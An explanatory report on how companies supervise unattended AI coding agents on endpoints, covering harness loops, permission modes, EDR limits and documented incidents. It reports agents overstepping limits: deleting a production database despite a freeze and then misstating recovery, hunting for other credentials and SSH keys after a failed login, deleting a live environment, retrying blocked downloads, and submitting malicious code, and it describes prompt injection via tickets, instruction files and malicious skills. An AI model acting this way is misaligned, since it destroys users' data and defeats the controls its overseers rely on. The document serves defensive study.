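# Supervising unattended AI agents on company machines

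## What is an unattended agent, and what does supervising one involve?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools and act on what they return. It uses those tools to read files, run commands, search the web and query other systems. Software work is by far the most common use. It made up nearly half of the tool calls in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study that sampled about a million calls to its Claude models.

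An agent runs unattended when its actions can take effect without a person having the chance to see and refuse each one first. This can be the case even if the person who typed the request a minute earlier is still in the room. The agent works on endpoints, which include laptops, developers' remote machines, and servers. Supervision is whatever a company uses in place of a person watching each action. In practice, this means software limits, automatic checks, records, and people who read the records later.

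### One task, step by step

A developer going home at six might, for example, ask a coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code to find out why a rounding test in the company's invoicing code fails and to fix it. Each of these agents consists of a program on the machine, called the harness, and a model that usually runs on a provider's servers. The harness receives the request, combines it with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a few facts about the machine, such as the current folder, and sends the resulting prompt to the model.

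The model returns either a final answer or one or more tool calls, which are structured requests to do something. Here it requests a test run. Nothing has happened on the laptop yet. The harness checks the request against its permission settings, runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back to the model. The model's next reply requests two files, and the one after that requests an edit and a second test run. The tests pass, the model replies with a short summary and no tool call, and the loop ends. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* traces a session with almost the same steps and four model replies. Harder tasks run much longer. Bolin (2026) mentions in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user, and Anthropic's development kit sets no default limit on rounds or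 spending.

The model does not act on the machine directly; the harness runs its built-in tools. According to Anthropic, the harness in Claude Code also enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt affect only what the model attempts. An agent may therefore still try to push code after a developer writes "don't push anything", but if an administrator has blocked the push command in the settings, the harness will stop any command that the rule matches.

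A refusal does not end the run either. If the rounding test needs a missing library and company settings forbid downloading it, the harness returns a rejection message as the tool's result. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The different approach may be a harmless workaround or another way to download the same library, so a rule that blocks one command does not necessarily prevent the outcome.

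The harness stops when the model stops requesting tools, so the end of the loop is also weak evidence that the work is done. Anthropic therefore treats an independent check, such as a test suite or a build, as a precondition for unattended runs. Without one, the agent alone decides whether it has finished. The invoicing task includes such a check, but it is less reliable if the agent can also edit the test.

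Many tools come from outside the harness. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a common standard for connecting agents to external tools and data, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. If the agent looks up the rounding rule in the company's ticket system, the call probably goes through an MCP server. Codex runs its own shell commands in a sandbox, a boundary outside the model that limits which files, processes and network addresses the commands can reach. Bolin points out that the sandbox does not cover MCP tools, which have to enforce their own guardrails. Two consecutive calls in one task can therefore run under quite different limits.

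### Degrees of attendance

At one end, a person approves each action. According to Anthropic, in Claude Code's Manual mode the harness pauses for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. This suits a developer at the keyboard, but overnight the invoicing task would be stuck at its first approval prompt until morning.

More often the person is nearby, letting actions through and interrupting when something looks wrong. By the definition above, this session is already unattended, because the person learns of most actions after they have happened. In Anthropic's measurements from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let everything through automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's stretches of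 work, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and argues that being able to intervene matters more than approving everything. That seems fair for the median stretch, which lasted around 45 seconds. It is less convincing for the longest one in a thousand, which grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, because the interruption rate doesn't measure whether anyone was watching the rest of the time.

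Those figures come from a time when Claude Code asked for approval by default. In recent versions, sessions that a person opens in a terminal or in VS Code start in what Anthropic calls auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic warns that this mode does not guarantee safety. Unless administrators turn it off, an ordinary session on a developer's laptop now starts unattended.

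Switching approvals off can mean several things. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates the sandbox, which limits what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. A user can turn off every prompt but keep the sandbox, so that the agent works freely inside one folder with no network access. Another option removes both, and OpenAI recommends against it. Claude Code has a similar split between modes that carry very different risks. One skips nearly all prompts and lets the actions run, while another refuses any action that would have caused a prompt unless someone approved it in advance.

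Some runs start with nobody at the keyboard. A build pipeline, which automatically assembles and tests software when developers submit changes, can start an agent when a test fails. Codex has read-only access by default in such runs, according to OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode*, which gives an example close to the invoicing task. In that example, one job can only read the repository. It has Codex write a fix and saves it as a patch. A separate job, which can write to the repository but does not have the key to the model, opens a pull request, a proposed change for people to review. Nobody watches the agent, but a person can review the result before it becomes part of the product. Scheduled runs on a laptop may lack that separation. OpenAI's *Automations* describes recurring background tasks on the user's own machine that can modify files the user is still working on.

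A hosted agent runs on a provider's machines or in the company's own cloud, and keeps working when the employee's laptop is closed. Anthropic lets users save a prompt that runs on a schedule or when triggered by another program or an event in a code repository. Commits and messages from these runs appear under the user's name. The saved prompt sets the task but doesn't count as consent to particular actions along the way, so when an action still needs a person's approval, the run stops and waits for someone to open it. OpenAI says the hosted version of Codex works in isolated containers, without internet access unless the customer enables it. A hosted agent like this cannot damage files on the employee's laptop, but security software on the laptop cannot record its activity either.

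### The equipment companies already have

Companies supervised endpoints long before agents arrived, and most controls in use now build on those earlier tools. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records and blocks suspicious process, file and network activity. A White House (2021) memorandum to federal agencies defined EDR as continuous monitoring and data collection on endpoints combined with automatic, rule-based response. IBM's *What is endpoint detection and response (EDR)?* describes its purpose as catching threats that get past antivirus software, and dates recognition of the category to 2013. During the invoicing task, EDR software could record the harness starting a test process and changing a source file. The company might not want an agent to do this, even if it doesn't look like an attack. Underhill's (2026) *Why Local AI Agents Are Creating a New Governance Blind Spot*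 reports the view of Josh McCarthy, an executive at the security vendor Arms Cyber, that EDR typically looks for malicious behaviour and does not govern legitimate AI programs. McCarthy has a commercial interest in this gap, but his description fits IBM's account of EDR's purpose.

Companies use mobile device management (MDM) to install settings on their machines. MDM was first developed for phones and tablets, and *Mobile Device Security*, from the US standards agency NIST, shows a company using it to apply configurations and management policies to the Apple and Android devices it owns. Companies now also use MDM to install agent settings on computers. OpenAI (2026), describing its internal use of Codex, lists managed preferences on Macs among the ways it keeps its configuration consistent. MDM can put a setting on a machine, but it doesn't record what an agent does there afterwards.

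Records from many machines go to a central log store, often called a SIEM (security information and event management) system. The NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency, says these systems collect, aggregate and correlate logs so that defenders can find threats. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists EDR tools, operating systems, cloud services and network devices among the sources to include. The security operations team uses this store to investigate alerts and respond to incidents. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an account of Uber's agent-monitoring system, describes the usual order of work as a quick first pass meant to miss nothing, followed by a slower investigation that draws on source code, known attack methods and company policy.

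The usual logs hold only part of what an investigator needs to understand an agent's work. According to OpenAI, they mostly record what happened, and defenders have to work out why. Agent telemetry, which records prompts, tool calls, approvals and results, supplies some of the missing context.

### Neither a fixed program nor an employee

A backup program performs the same steps every night, so a security team can learn the pattern once and investigate departures from it. An agent given the same request on two nights may run different commands, because each step depends on the model's output and on everything the agent has read so far, including error messages, web pages and documents that outsiders wrote. Approving the program therefore gives much less assurance than it would for ordinary software, because a known, signed harness may still run commands that nobody has reviewed.

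Employees also choose their next step, but companies have long relied on them working at human speed, knowing something of what colleagues would object to, and having to explain themselves afterwards. An agent can run a long series of commands before anyone has read the first one. It also usually has the developer's permissions, so it can access whatever the developer can, not just what the rounding test requires. Logs may also record the agent's actions under the developer's name, even if the developer was asleep at the time.

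### The work of supervision

To supervise the invoicing task, the company first has to find the agent, which means knowing that a harness is installed on this laptop and which tools it connects to. It has to set a policy on which agents and models staff may use, in which permission modes, and with which MCP servers. The firmest way to do this is managed policy, which an administrator deploys and an ordinary user cannot override. The company then has to confine the run, so that the agent can reach the invoicing code but not, say, the payroll database, and check individual actions that fall inside those limits but could still do harm. Afterwards, a person or program has to review what the agent did. The company must also be able to stop the agent at any moment, which takes more than closing a window when the run is hosted elsewhere or has started other processes.

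Confining and checking happen before an action takes effect. They need an enforcement point, a place in the agent's work where a control can allow, change or refuse the action. One example is a hook, where the harness lets an outside program inspect a prompt, tool call or result. The decision must be quick and based on partial information, since the rest of the session has not happened yet. Too many wrong refusals will make an overnight task fail, which gives developers a motive to loosen the settings.

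Review happens afterwards and can use the whole session, including the original request, but it detects problems late. Uber's sensor collects agent records once an hour, so a password that an agent sends out just after one collection may go unnoticed until the next. Li and colleagues accept that delay for investigation and add hooks that block serious credential leaks immediately.

A company can wait longer to review an agent's action if it can undo that action. It can easily reverse a bad edit to the invoicing code, for example, but not an email to a customer. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample appeared irreversible, though a Claude model classified the calls and Anthropic could not see what its customers' systems did with each one. At that average rate, an agent making 300 calls in a night would take two or three irreversible actions. A review the next morning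 could find that the agent had emailed a customer, but only a control applied before sending could have stopped the email.

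## What has gone wrong when nobody was watching?

The failures that companies and reporters have documented since 2025 have several distinct causes. An agent may misread or ignore an instruction, do more than the task requires, or encounter content or software that an attacker has prepared. Sometimes an agent works as designed but sends out far more data than its user expects. A safeguard against one of these problems may not prevent another.

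Most well-known cases are single events, so they give little idea of what a company will see in an ordinary week. The broadest view of everyday use comes from Uber, where by 2026 Li and colleagues were monitoring about 30,000 laptops and remote developer machines, with more than 200,000 agent sessions a day.

### Credentials leaving the company

The most common problem at Uber was secrets leaving the company. Li and colleagues found hundreds of serious cases, in which long-lived credentials such as passwords and access keys went to AI vendors, model providers and MCP servers.

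This can happen without any attack. Suppose the agent working on the rounding test has an ordinary reason to open a configuration file that contains a database password. The password then goes to the model's provider with the rest of the conversation, though nobody meant to share it.

These credentials were exposed rather than stolen, and a password held by a model provider is a smaller problem than one held by a criminal. Uber still had to start replacing them because it could not take them back. According to Li and colleagues, there were soon more alerts about credentials than staff could review by hand, and by the time an alert appeared, the secret had often already leaked. Uber added its blocking hooks in response.

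The way agents connect to other systems adds to the problem. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for hardware-based agent logins, cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers. Of these, 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a service grant limited access without sharing a password. The proposal also cites a survey of GitHub, where developers share code, that found 24,008 secrets in public MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them valid.

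Passwords and keys tend to have recognisable formats. Uber also found agents writing programs that streamed company data out past data-loss prevention filters. Li and colleagues say unintentional leaks like this are common because agents cannot tell sensitive data from other data.

### Misread and ignored instructions

One Uber employee asked an agent to delete folder A and its subfolders, and the agent also deleted a separate folder called "A B". Another asked for a cleanup, and the agent deleted all the files. Li and colleagues blame the vagueness of natural language, which explains the cleanup better than the first case, where the user had named the folder. The agents' built-in checks cover the best-known deletion command, but Uber found that they don't cover its internal tools. The agents lacked a check that each deletion stays within the request, and a sandbox to limit the damage when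 one does not.

The best-known case of an ignored instruction comes from Replit, a platform where people build and host software by chatting with an agent. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing it and had frozen all changes to the project. He had been working with the agent for nine days, according to an interview with Replit's chief executive quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog post. The agent still wiped a live database holding data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts. It then told Lemkin that he could not roll the deletion back, but he tried anyway and recovered the data.

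When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had panicked at empty query results and broken an explicit instruction not to proceed without approval. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a model generates such an explanation afterwards, when asked, and this one had just given wrong information about the recovery.

The agent was working in development but could also write to the production database, and the freeze did not technically prevent a deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that development and production databases would be separated automatically, along with better recovery and a planning-only mode for the agent. With separate databases, the same command would have destroyed only test data.

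### More than the task required

An agent can also cause trouble by pursuing the right goal in the wrong way. At Uber, one agent failed to log in to a system because a certificate had expired. It should have asked the user to log in again. Instead it looked for other credentials, set off EDR alerts, found SSH keys, which open connections to other machines, and began exploring developers' remote machines. Li and colleagues mention no lasting damage, but the agent could do this only because it had access to usable credentials and nothing stopped it when the login failed. Tighter limits also have a drawback, since Uber's users complain about agents that do too little as well.

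In December 2025 an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) led to a public dispute over whether an agent was to blame. According to a Financial Times report summarised by the radio station WIXX, engineers had allowed Amazon's coding agent Kiro to make certain changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted for 13 hours a system that customers used. According to The Decoder, a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that there had been at least two outages in which engineers had let an agent work without intervention. The employee called the outages small but entirely foreseeable.

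Amazon rejects this account. It blames the interruption on user error, a role with misconfigured access, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer inquired about it. Amazon calls the report of a second AWS outage entirely false. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes an AWS spokesperson as saying that Kiro requests authorisation before any action by default.

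Both explanations could be true. A role with too much access would explain how Kiro could delete a live environment, but not why it would choose deletion as a repair, and Amazon did not address the reported deletion in its statement. The default does not settle the question either, because users can configure which actions Kiro takes. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. This makes sense under either explanation, because it requires a second person's review before a developer's tools can reach a live system.

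Uber and Amazon were running the agents that caused them trouble, but in July 2026 agents attacked an outside company. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer data. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The intrusion had run over a weekend, and one of Hugging Face's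 remedies was to make serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day.

Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that an agent in one of its cyber security tests had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI says its monitoring flagged suspicious traffic on the morning of 28 July, and that staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. The agent had already submitted the code by then. AISI knows of no real-world harm but treats the case as a serious security incident, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI had disabled the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, so the test differs considerably from an employee's use of a released product.

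### Hostile software and content

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a software-building tool with about six million installs a week. They had stolen a key that let them publish to npm, a registry from which developers download JavaScript packages. The malicious versions stayed online for four hours. On a machine that installed one, a script searched for sensitive data, tried to get AI agents already on the machine to help, and uploaded the results to a public GitHub page. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) is Nx's own account of the attack.

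The damage was large, but conventional malicious code did most of it and the agents contributed little. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security vendor Wiz, counts more than 1,700 users whose secrets became public and over 2,000 distinct, verified secrets. The attackers then used stolen GitHub keys to make more than 6,700 private code repositories public. About half of the victims had an agent installed, and the agents succeeded in sending out data in under a quarter of cases. The 20,000 files in Wiz's sample contained fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets.

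According to Wiz's figures, Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and default folder limits in Google's Gemini tool stopped almost a quarter of its runs. The folder limits look like the more dependable barrier, because Claude's refusals varied with the attackers' wording. On many machines, however, nothing stopped a hostile program from starting an agent with approvals switched off. Any program running under the developer's account could also read the credentials, a weakness that *Agent Authenticator* identifies in its review of five incidents. Nx has since stopped using the kind of publishing key that the attackers stole, and now requires a person to approve each release.

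More recent attacks have targeted agents' add-ons, such as skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes scripts for a particular task. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes August 2026 findings by the security vendor Zenity that attackers had cloned skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of skills was downloaded 1.7 million times, although the download count does not show how many machines lost anything. A company that reviewed such a skill only at installation would have missed the code added later.

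Approving an add-on by name can also fail. On 29 October 2026, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace run by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), the tampering affected two releases for Windows and macOS, and an Anthropic staff member said the versions on the company's official channels were fine. The tampered copy had the genuine extension's name, so a list of permitted names would have allowed it.

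Li and colleagues describe supply chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others install, as "not rare" and increasing quickly. They also found skills that collected unnecessary information from developers' machines. To guard against such problems, Uber scans skills and runs an internal package registry that holds new versions back for a while. A one-day delay would have outlasted both the Nx packages and the tampered extension, which were each available for less than a day. A delay helps only if somebody else discovers the problem in the meantime, so it would do less against a skill whose malicious code goes unnoticed for weeks.

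### A tool that sends more than its user expects

In July 2026 a security researcher inspected the network traffic of Grok Build, a coding agent from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (still called xAI in some reports), and found that it was uploading entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage. In one test it sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* reports that the uploads included past versions of the code and any keys saved with it, although the company had marketed the tool as not transmitting code. One user who started the agent in their home folder reported that it had uploaded SSH keys, a password manager database and private photos, according to Willison's *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*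 (2026).

The harness made the uploads itself, separately from the model's requests, so permission rules on tool calls would not have prevented them. The uploads included files the model had never opened. A company could have noticed them only by examining what left the machine, which is how the researcher found them.

Musk promised to delete all the uploaded data. SpaceXAI later acknowledged that it had retained data by default during the early beta, and said that it had ended the practice and had always honoured the choice of users who explicitly disabled uploads. *Grok Build's SSH Key Theft* (2026), an account of the researcher's tests by the security vendor Hyrax, reports that uploads continued after the researcher turned off the option to help improve the model. That option controlled whether the data was used for training, not whether it was uploaded. SpaceXAI may have been referring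 to another setting, but a developer could easily have thought that turning this one off kept code on the laptop.

The company stopped the uploads by changing a setting on its own servers, without updating the program. CyberInsider notes that the company could in theory reverse the change the same way. A security team that had approved a particular version of Grok Build therefore could not have relied on that version to keep behaving the same way. In its announcement, SpaceXAI did not say how many users were affected or exactly what it had stored. Deleting the data does not rule out that someone had already read it, so developers whose repositories contained credentials may still have to replace them.

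### Is prompt injection rare?

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page or a support ticket, so that the agent acts against its user's wishes. Companies disagree about how much attention it deserves. Li and colleagues list it among common misconceptions about agent security. They found it "surprisingly rare in production", attribute this to model developers' heavy investment in defences, and conclude that Uber does not need to act at present. Microsoft, by contrast, builds its endpoint protection for agents around this threat.

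However, the design of Microsoft's product doesn't show how common the attack is. Microsoft sells to companies with very different agents and habits, and it may reasonably guard against an attack that is rare but damaging. It also has a commercial interest in the threat. Uber's finding is better evidence of frequency because it comes from actual use, though at a single company that had taken precautions. Uber had blocked OpenClaw, an agent it considered too risky, and it requires a security review before staff can adopt any new agent.

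Attacks that Uber overlooked are probably not the main explanation, unless real attacks look very different from the published ones. Uber's detector missed 14 of 42 malicious tasks in the company's own benchmark, which covers many kinds of attack, but Li and colleagues report that it caught all 38 in AgentDojo, a public set of prompt injection tests.

Classification may account for some of the gap. Uber counts malicious skills as supply chain attacks, which it does not consider rare. But a skill is mostly written instructions, so another company could count a malicious one as prompt injection. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* reports a case that would fit either label. In October 2026 the security company Forever Security described an instruction file in a Downloads folder, written to get Codex to install a malicious package.

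Who can write to the agent probably matters more. A coding agent inside a company mostly reads its user's requests and the company's own code, while a customer support agent reads messages from anyone. Li and colleagues accept that attackers can trick outward-facing agents, but consider those agents' actions easy to track. They built their system to cover both kinds of agent, but their published results do not give separate rates for each, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

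Internal agents also read text from strangers, sometimes indirectly. Uber recreated an attack that Zenity had published, in which an email from outside automatically produced a ticket with hidden instructions. A developer's coding agent, which dealt with no customers, read the ticket, collected credentials from the machine and sent them out. Uber's detector flagged several stages of the attack, but this was a controlled test. The case for taking no action is weaker wherever an agent with access to credentials also reads tickets or email. Uber's decision to prioritize leaked credentials seems right for an agent that sees only internal code.

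### How often does harm occur?

These incidents don't show what share of sessions cause harm. Calculating that would require counts of harmful sessions and of all sessions, and incident reports cover only some of the harmful ones. Companies don't always volunteer what they know. Amazon's public account of its December outage was a response to a newspaper story from the day before. Companies also can't report what they haven't noticed. After the Nx attack, Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations whose data had leaked, and the vast majority said they hadn't known.

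The closest figure to an incident rate comes from Uber. Li and colleagues report that its filter for credentials in prompts correctly caught 206 across hundreds of thousands of sessions, with six false alarms. That is roughly one credential per 1,000 to 5,000 sessions. The filter only recognises known patterns, and the figure counts distinct credentials rather than sessions. It also measures near misses rather than harm, because the filter blocked these prompts. Li and colleagues describe other kinds of attack as exceedingly rare in production but give no rate for them.

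Analysts judged 34% of the Uber alerts they reviewed to be real problems and 49% to be false. The other 17% correctly detected activity that was harmless, mostly the company's own security testing. These shares measure the quality of the alerts, but without the number of alerts per session, they don't show how often harm occurred.

Tests can give exact counts, but their conditions are unusual. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with safeguards off, and in 10 of those runs, or about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* quotes these figures and adds that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic conducted a much wider search, but only for the most serious cases, after four incidents in which a misconfiguration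 had connected supposedly offline security tests to the internet. It had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no further cases of similar severity.

Neither result applies to an agent fixing a rounding test. To measure its own rate, a company would have to record every session, decide in advance what counts as harm, and have people check a random sample of the sessions that raised no alert.

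## Why do agents confuse existing endpoint security?

EDR software detects intruders largely by how programs behave, because many intruders use no malware. The EDR vendor CrowdStrike found that 82% of detections in 2025 involved no malware, according to the security news site The Hacker News. The attackers used valid credentials and trusted tools instead. Coding agents use the same credentials and tools for ordinary work, so they trigger rules meant to catch intruders.

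### What endpoint software records

EDR software records file changes, network connections, and which program started which. It uses the records of program starts to build a tree of processes, or running programs. In the invoicing task, the tree might show that a terminal started Claude Code, which started a shell (a program that runs typed commands), which started the test.

The software then compares this activity with rules. Vendors often sort the rules by the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods by goals such as stealing credentials or surviving a restart. If a word processor starts a shell and the shell downloads a program, the sequence matches a familiar attack, even though the word processor and the shell are both legitimate. Some rules block the action, while silent rules only record it so that analysts can combine it with other events.

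Suppose the agent now changes one file in the invoicing code. EDR software can record the time of the change, the file, the program that changed it and the programs above that one in the tree. As Li and colleagues point out, it does not record the user's prompt, the model's reasoning or the MCP tools involved. The record would look the same whether the developer asked for the edit or the agent was following hidden instructions in a ticket.

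The agent's own log has the opposite gap. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a malicious web page that leads an agent to insert a back door into some code. The agent's log might show only that it ran a script successfully, while the system's records show a shell writing to a file. Neither record alone shows that a harmless request has turned into a harmful action.

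Endpoint records can also omit basic events such as file reads. *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025), a detection rule from the security vendor Elastic, covers AI tools that open SSH keys or cloud credentials. According to its description, the rule receives only file-creation events on Linux, so it would not detect an agent that read an existing key there.

In *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’* (Alspach, 2026), Corde makes a stronger claim, that traditional EDR cannot see what sits inside agent platforms. Corde is a product executive at SentinelOne, which competes in this market. The claim is too strong for commands that run on the laptop, which EDR software records and sometimes blocks. It is more accurate for work that an agent does through a remote MCP server. If the agent deletes a ticket that way, the laptop's EDR software may record only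 a network connection.

### A week of alerts on Windows

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* shows which rules agents trigger in practice. The security vendor examined seven days of June 2026 data from its Windows endpoint software, covering activity by programs that agents had started. Credential access accounted for 56.2% of hits on blocking rules, and execution (running code in suspicious ways) for 28.8%. Another 4.1% came from a protection mode that stopped agents from running little-known programs. None of the programs that Sophos examined appeared malicious.

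By contrast, evasion of defences made up 38.5% of hits on silent rules, command and control (the traffic between an intruder and a compromised machine) made up 34.0%, and execution only 11.1%. Sophos attributes this mix to agents making network calls, starting other programs and writing commands in styles that attackers also use. These actions are probably too common in legitimate work for a vendor to block, whereas few ordinary programs need to decrypt saved passwords.

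Sophos counted unique machines rather than events, so a developer whose machine triggered a rule a hundred times could not dominate the results. But it did not report how many machines ran agents, or how many of those triggered nothing, so the study gives no rate per agent or per machine. The 56.2% therefore does not mean that more than half of agents tried to access credentials.

The largest group of credential blocks, 42.6%, came from a rule against programs that decrypt credentials saved in a browser. In one case, Claude Code was automating a browser session with a popular add-on called GStack, which decrypted the browser's stored data. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but thinks the rule was right to block it. In another case, Claude closed the running browser and started a script that read its credential store. Claude also listed the credentials saved in Windows. Someone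 had started that agent with its permission prompts switched off.

In a third case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download the installer for the Python programming language from its official site, using a built-in Windows tool that attackers often misuse. Sophos' software blocked the download. Codex tried variations for about ten minutes, then switched to a second built-in tool, which another rule blocked. Security teams have long taken this kind of persistence as a sign of a live intruder rather than a simple script.

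Cursor triggered a different rule when it tried to put a script in the Windows startup folder, where it would have run at every login. The file's name suggested a link to an application, but Sophos did not have the script's contents and could not tell what it was for.

Sophos says the shift in its data is not large yet but the trend is clear. The data cover a single week, which cannot show a trend, and Sophos calls the study a first pass.

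A larger sample comes from Intezer, a vendor whose platform sorts alerts automatically. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from Intezer's customers and found that roughly 73,000 (0.43%) involved AI tools. Fishbein classed 94.1% of these as noise, 5.8% as unsafe use and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks. The confirmed attack activity was phishing that used the names of AI companies as bait, and none of the attacks was a compromise caused by a company's own agent.

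Fishbein also reports 685% growth between February and June 2026, but describes it in one place as growth in the share of alerts and in another as growth in their number. Intezer was adding customers during the study, which could explain part of any increase in number. The quality of the alerts is a more immediate problem than their volume. The genuine installer for Anthropic's desktop app set off a ransomware rule at several companies. At one customer, a coding agent setting up its working environment triggered a single rule that produced 55% of all the "critical" verdicts in the AI-related data.

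### User, agent or intruder?

An analyst who sees an alert like these has to work out who was responsible. Before agents, the analyst could simply ask the employee. If the employee knew nothing about the activity, an intruder had probably taken over the machine. Fishbein observes that this inference no longer holds, because an agent acts under the employee's account and the employee often doesn't know what it did.

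Elia Zaitsev, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that a browser looks the same in most logs whether a person or an agent is using it. An analyst can follow the process tree upwards to see whether the browser started from the desktop or from an AI application.

This depends on recognising the agent in the process tree. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, recorded agents' system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. In one session for the security vendor Sysdig, an agent went through its loop five times in ten seconds. Each time, it started a new shell that ran one command and exited, and then the harness contacted the model again. The developer saw a single response, but producing it involved 64 program launches, several outgoing connections and a process tree several levels deep.

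The agents in that study also looked different from one another. Codex was a standalone program, but Claude Code came bundled with a general-purpose runtime called Bun, and Google's Gemini tool ran on the machine's shared copy of Node.js, which many other programs use. Hernández and Lo Prete therefore had to work out separately how to identify each one. An agent can also be just a short script that calls a model, an example given in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which describes an open-source detector. A list of known product names would miss such a script.

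Even a correct process tree shows only which program started another, not why. Elastic ran into this problem while investigating a developer's Mac where Claude Code was running with flags that reduced approval prompts. On 23 July 2026, shells under Claude Code sent a username and password to a web application at a temporary public address and retrieved spending figures. The session also opened a tunnel, which makes a service on the laptop reachable from the internet without changing the firewall. It then installed LaunchAgents, files that tell macOS to start programs automatically, so the tunnel would survive a restart. One of them ran a check every minute.

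Much of this looked like an intrusion. The session had repeatedly contacted the address until it got a response, much as malware contacts its controller, and a status message was in Cyrillic script. Security software had also been flagging tunnel and VPN programs on the machine since 20 July. But the same evidence fits a developer who had asked the agent to publish a private dashboard and keep it online. Elastic doesn't rule out either explanation, but recommends treating such a case as high severity. That seems right, because the tunnel could expose an internal application to the internet either way.

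The LaunchAgents made it even harder to trace activity to the AI agent. An alert about a second tunnel program first appeared under a shell, and later activity appeared under launchd, the part of macOS that starts LaunchAgents. Once the operating system starts a program on an AI agent's behalf, the agent may no longer appear above that program in the process tree.

Agents and intruders are sometimes active on the same machine. Huntress' *Codex Red* describes a developer who complained to Codex in March 2026 about a loud fan. The cause was a hidden program mining cryptocurrency for an attacker. Codex suggested slowing the processor, which quieted the fan but left the miner running. The developer then installed Huntress' EDR software, which raised alerts about both the attackers and Codex. One of the Codex commands only checked whether the developer's own application was responding, but an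 intruder looking for services to attack might have run a very similar command.

At least two groups of attackers were on the machine, and one stole keys and cloud credentials while the developer was using Codex to clean up. The EDR records alone were not enough to separate the attackers' commands from the agent's, even for experienced analysts who already suspected that both were present. The analysts also had to read the Codex session logs and chat history and match the timestamps, which Huntress calls necessary but time-consuming work.

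Investigators sometimes cannot tell whether a person or an agent installed malware. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviewed 86 cases from the year to June 2026 that analysts had tagged as involving AI. Of these, 25 were harmless developer tools setting off behavioural rules and 34 were real attacks, mostly fake versions of AI software. In two cases a malicious package had run on a customer's machine, but Sophos could not establish whether a person or an agent had installed it. The company would need to remove the malware either way, but it would not know whether to change its rules for staff or for agents.

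### Exempting, tuning or blocking

A security team could stop most of the noise by exempting known agents from behavioural rules, but anyone who took control of an exempt agent would be exempt too. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) tested such takeovers with 314 malicious instructions, covering 70 techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue. The researchers hid the instructions in files of coding rules, gave Cursor or GitHub Copilot a normal task and recorded which commands it ran. Compromised assistants could, for example, search a project's folders for sensitive files. EDR software that exempted the assistants from all behavioural rules would ignore that activity. Uber's experience suggests that such takeovers are rare inside a company, but the exemption would remove one of the controls that could detect them.

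The exemption would also be hard to limit to the right program. Gemini runs on a shared copy of Node.js, so a team that exempted Node.js to allow Gemini would also exempt everything else that uses that copy, including malicious packages like those in the Nx attack. Exempting a file name is no safer, because the fake AI software in Sophos's casework included a repackaged copy of Claude's program file that loaded malware.

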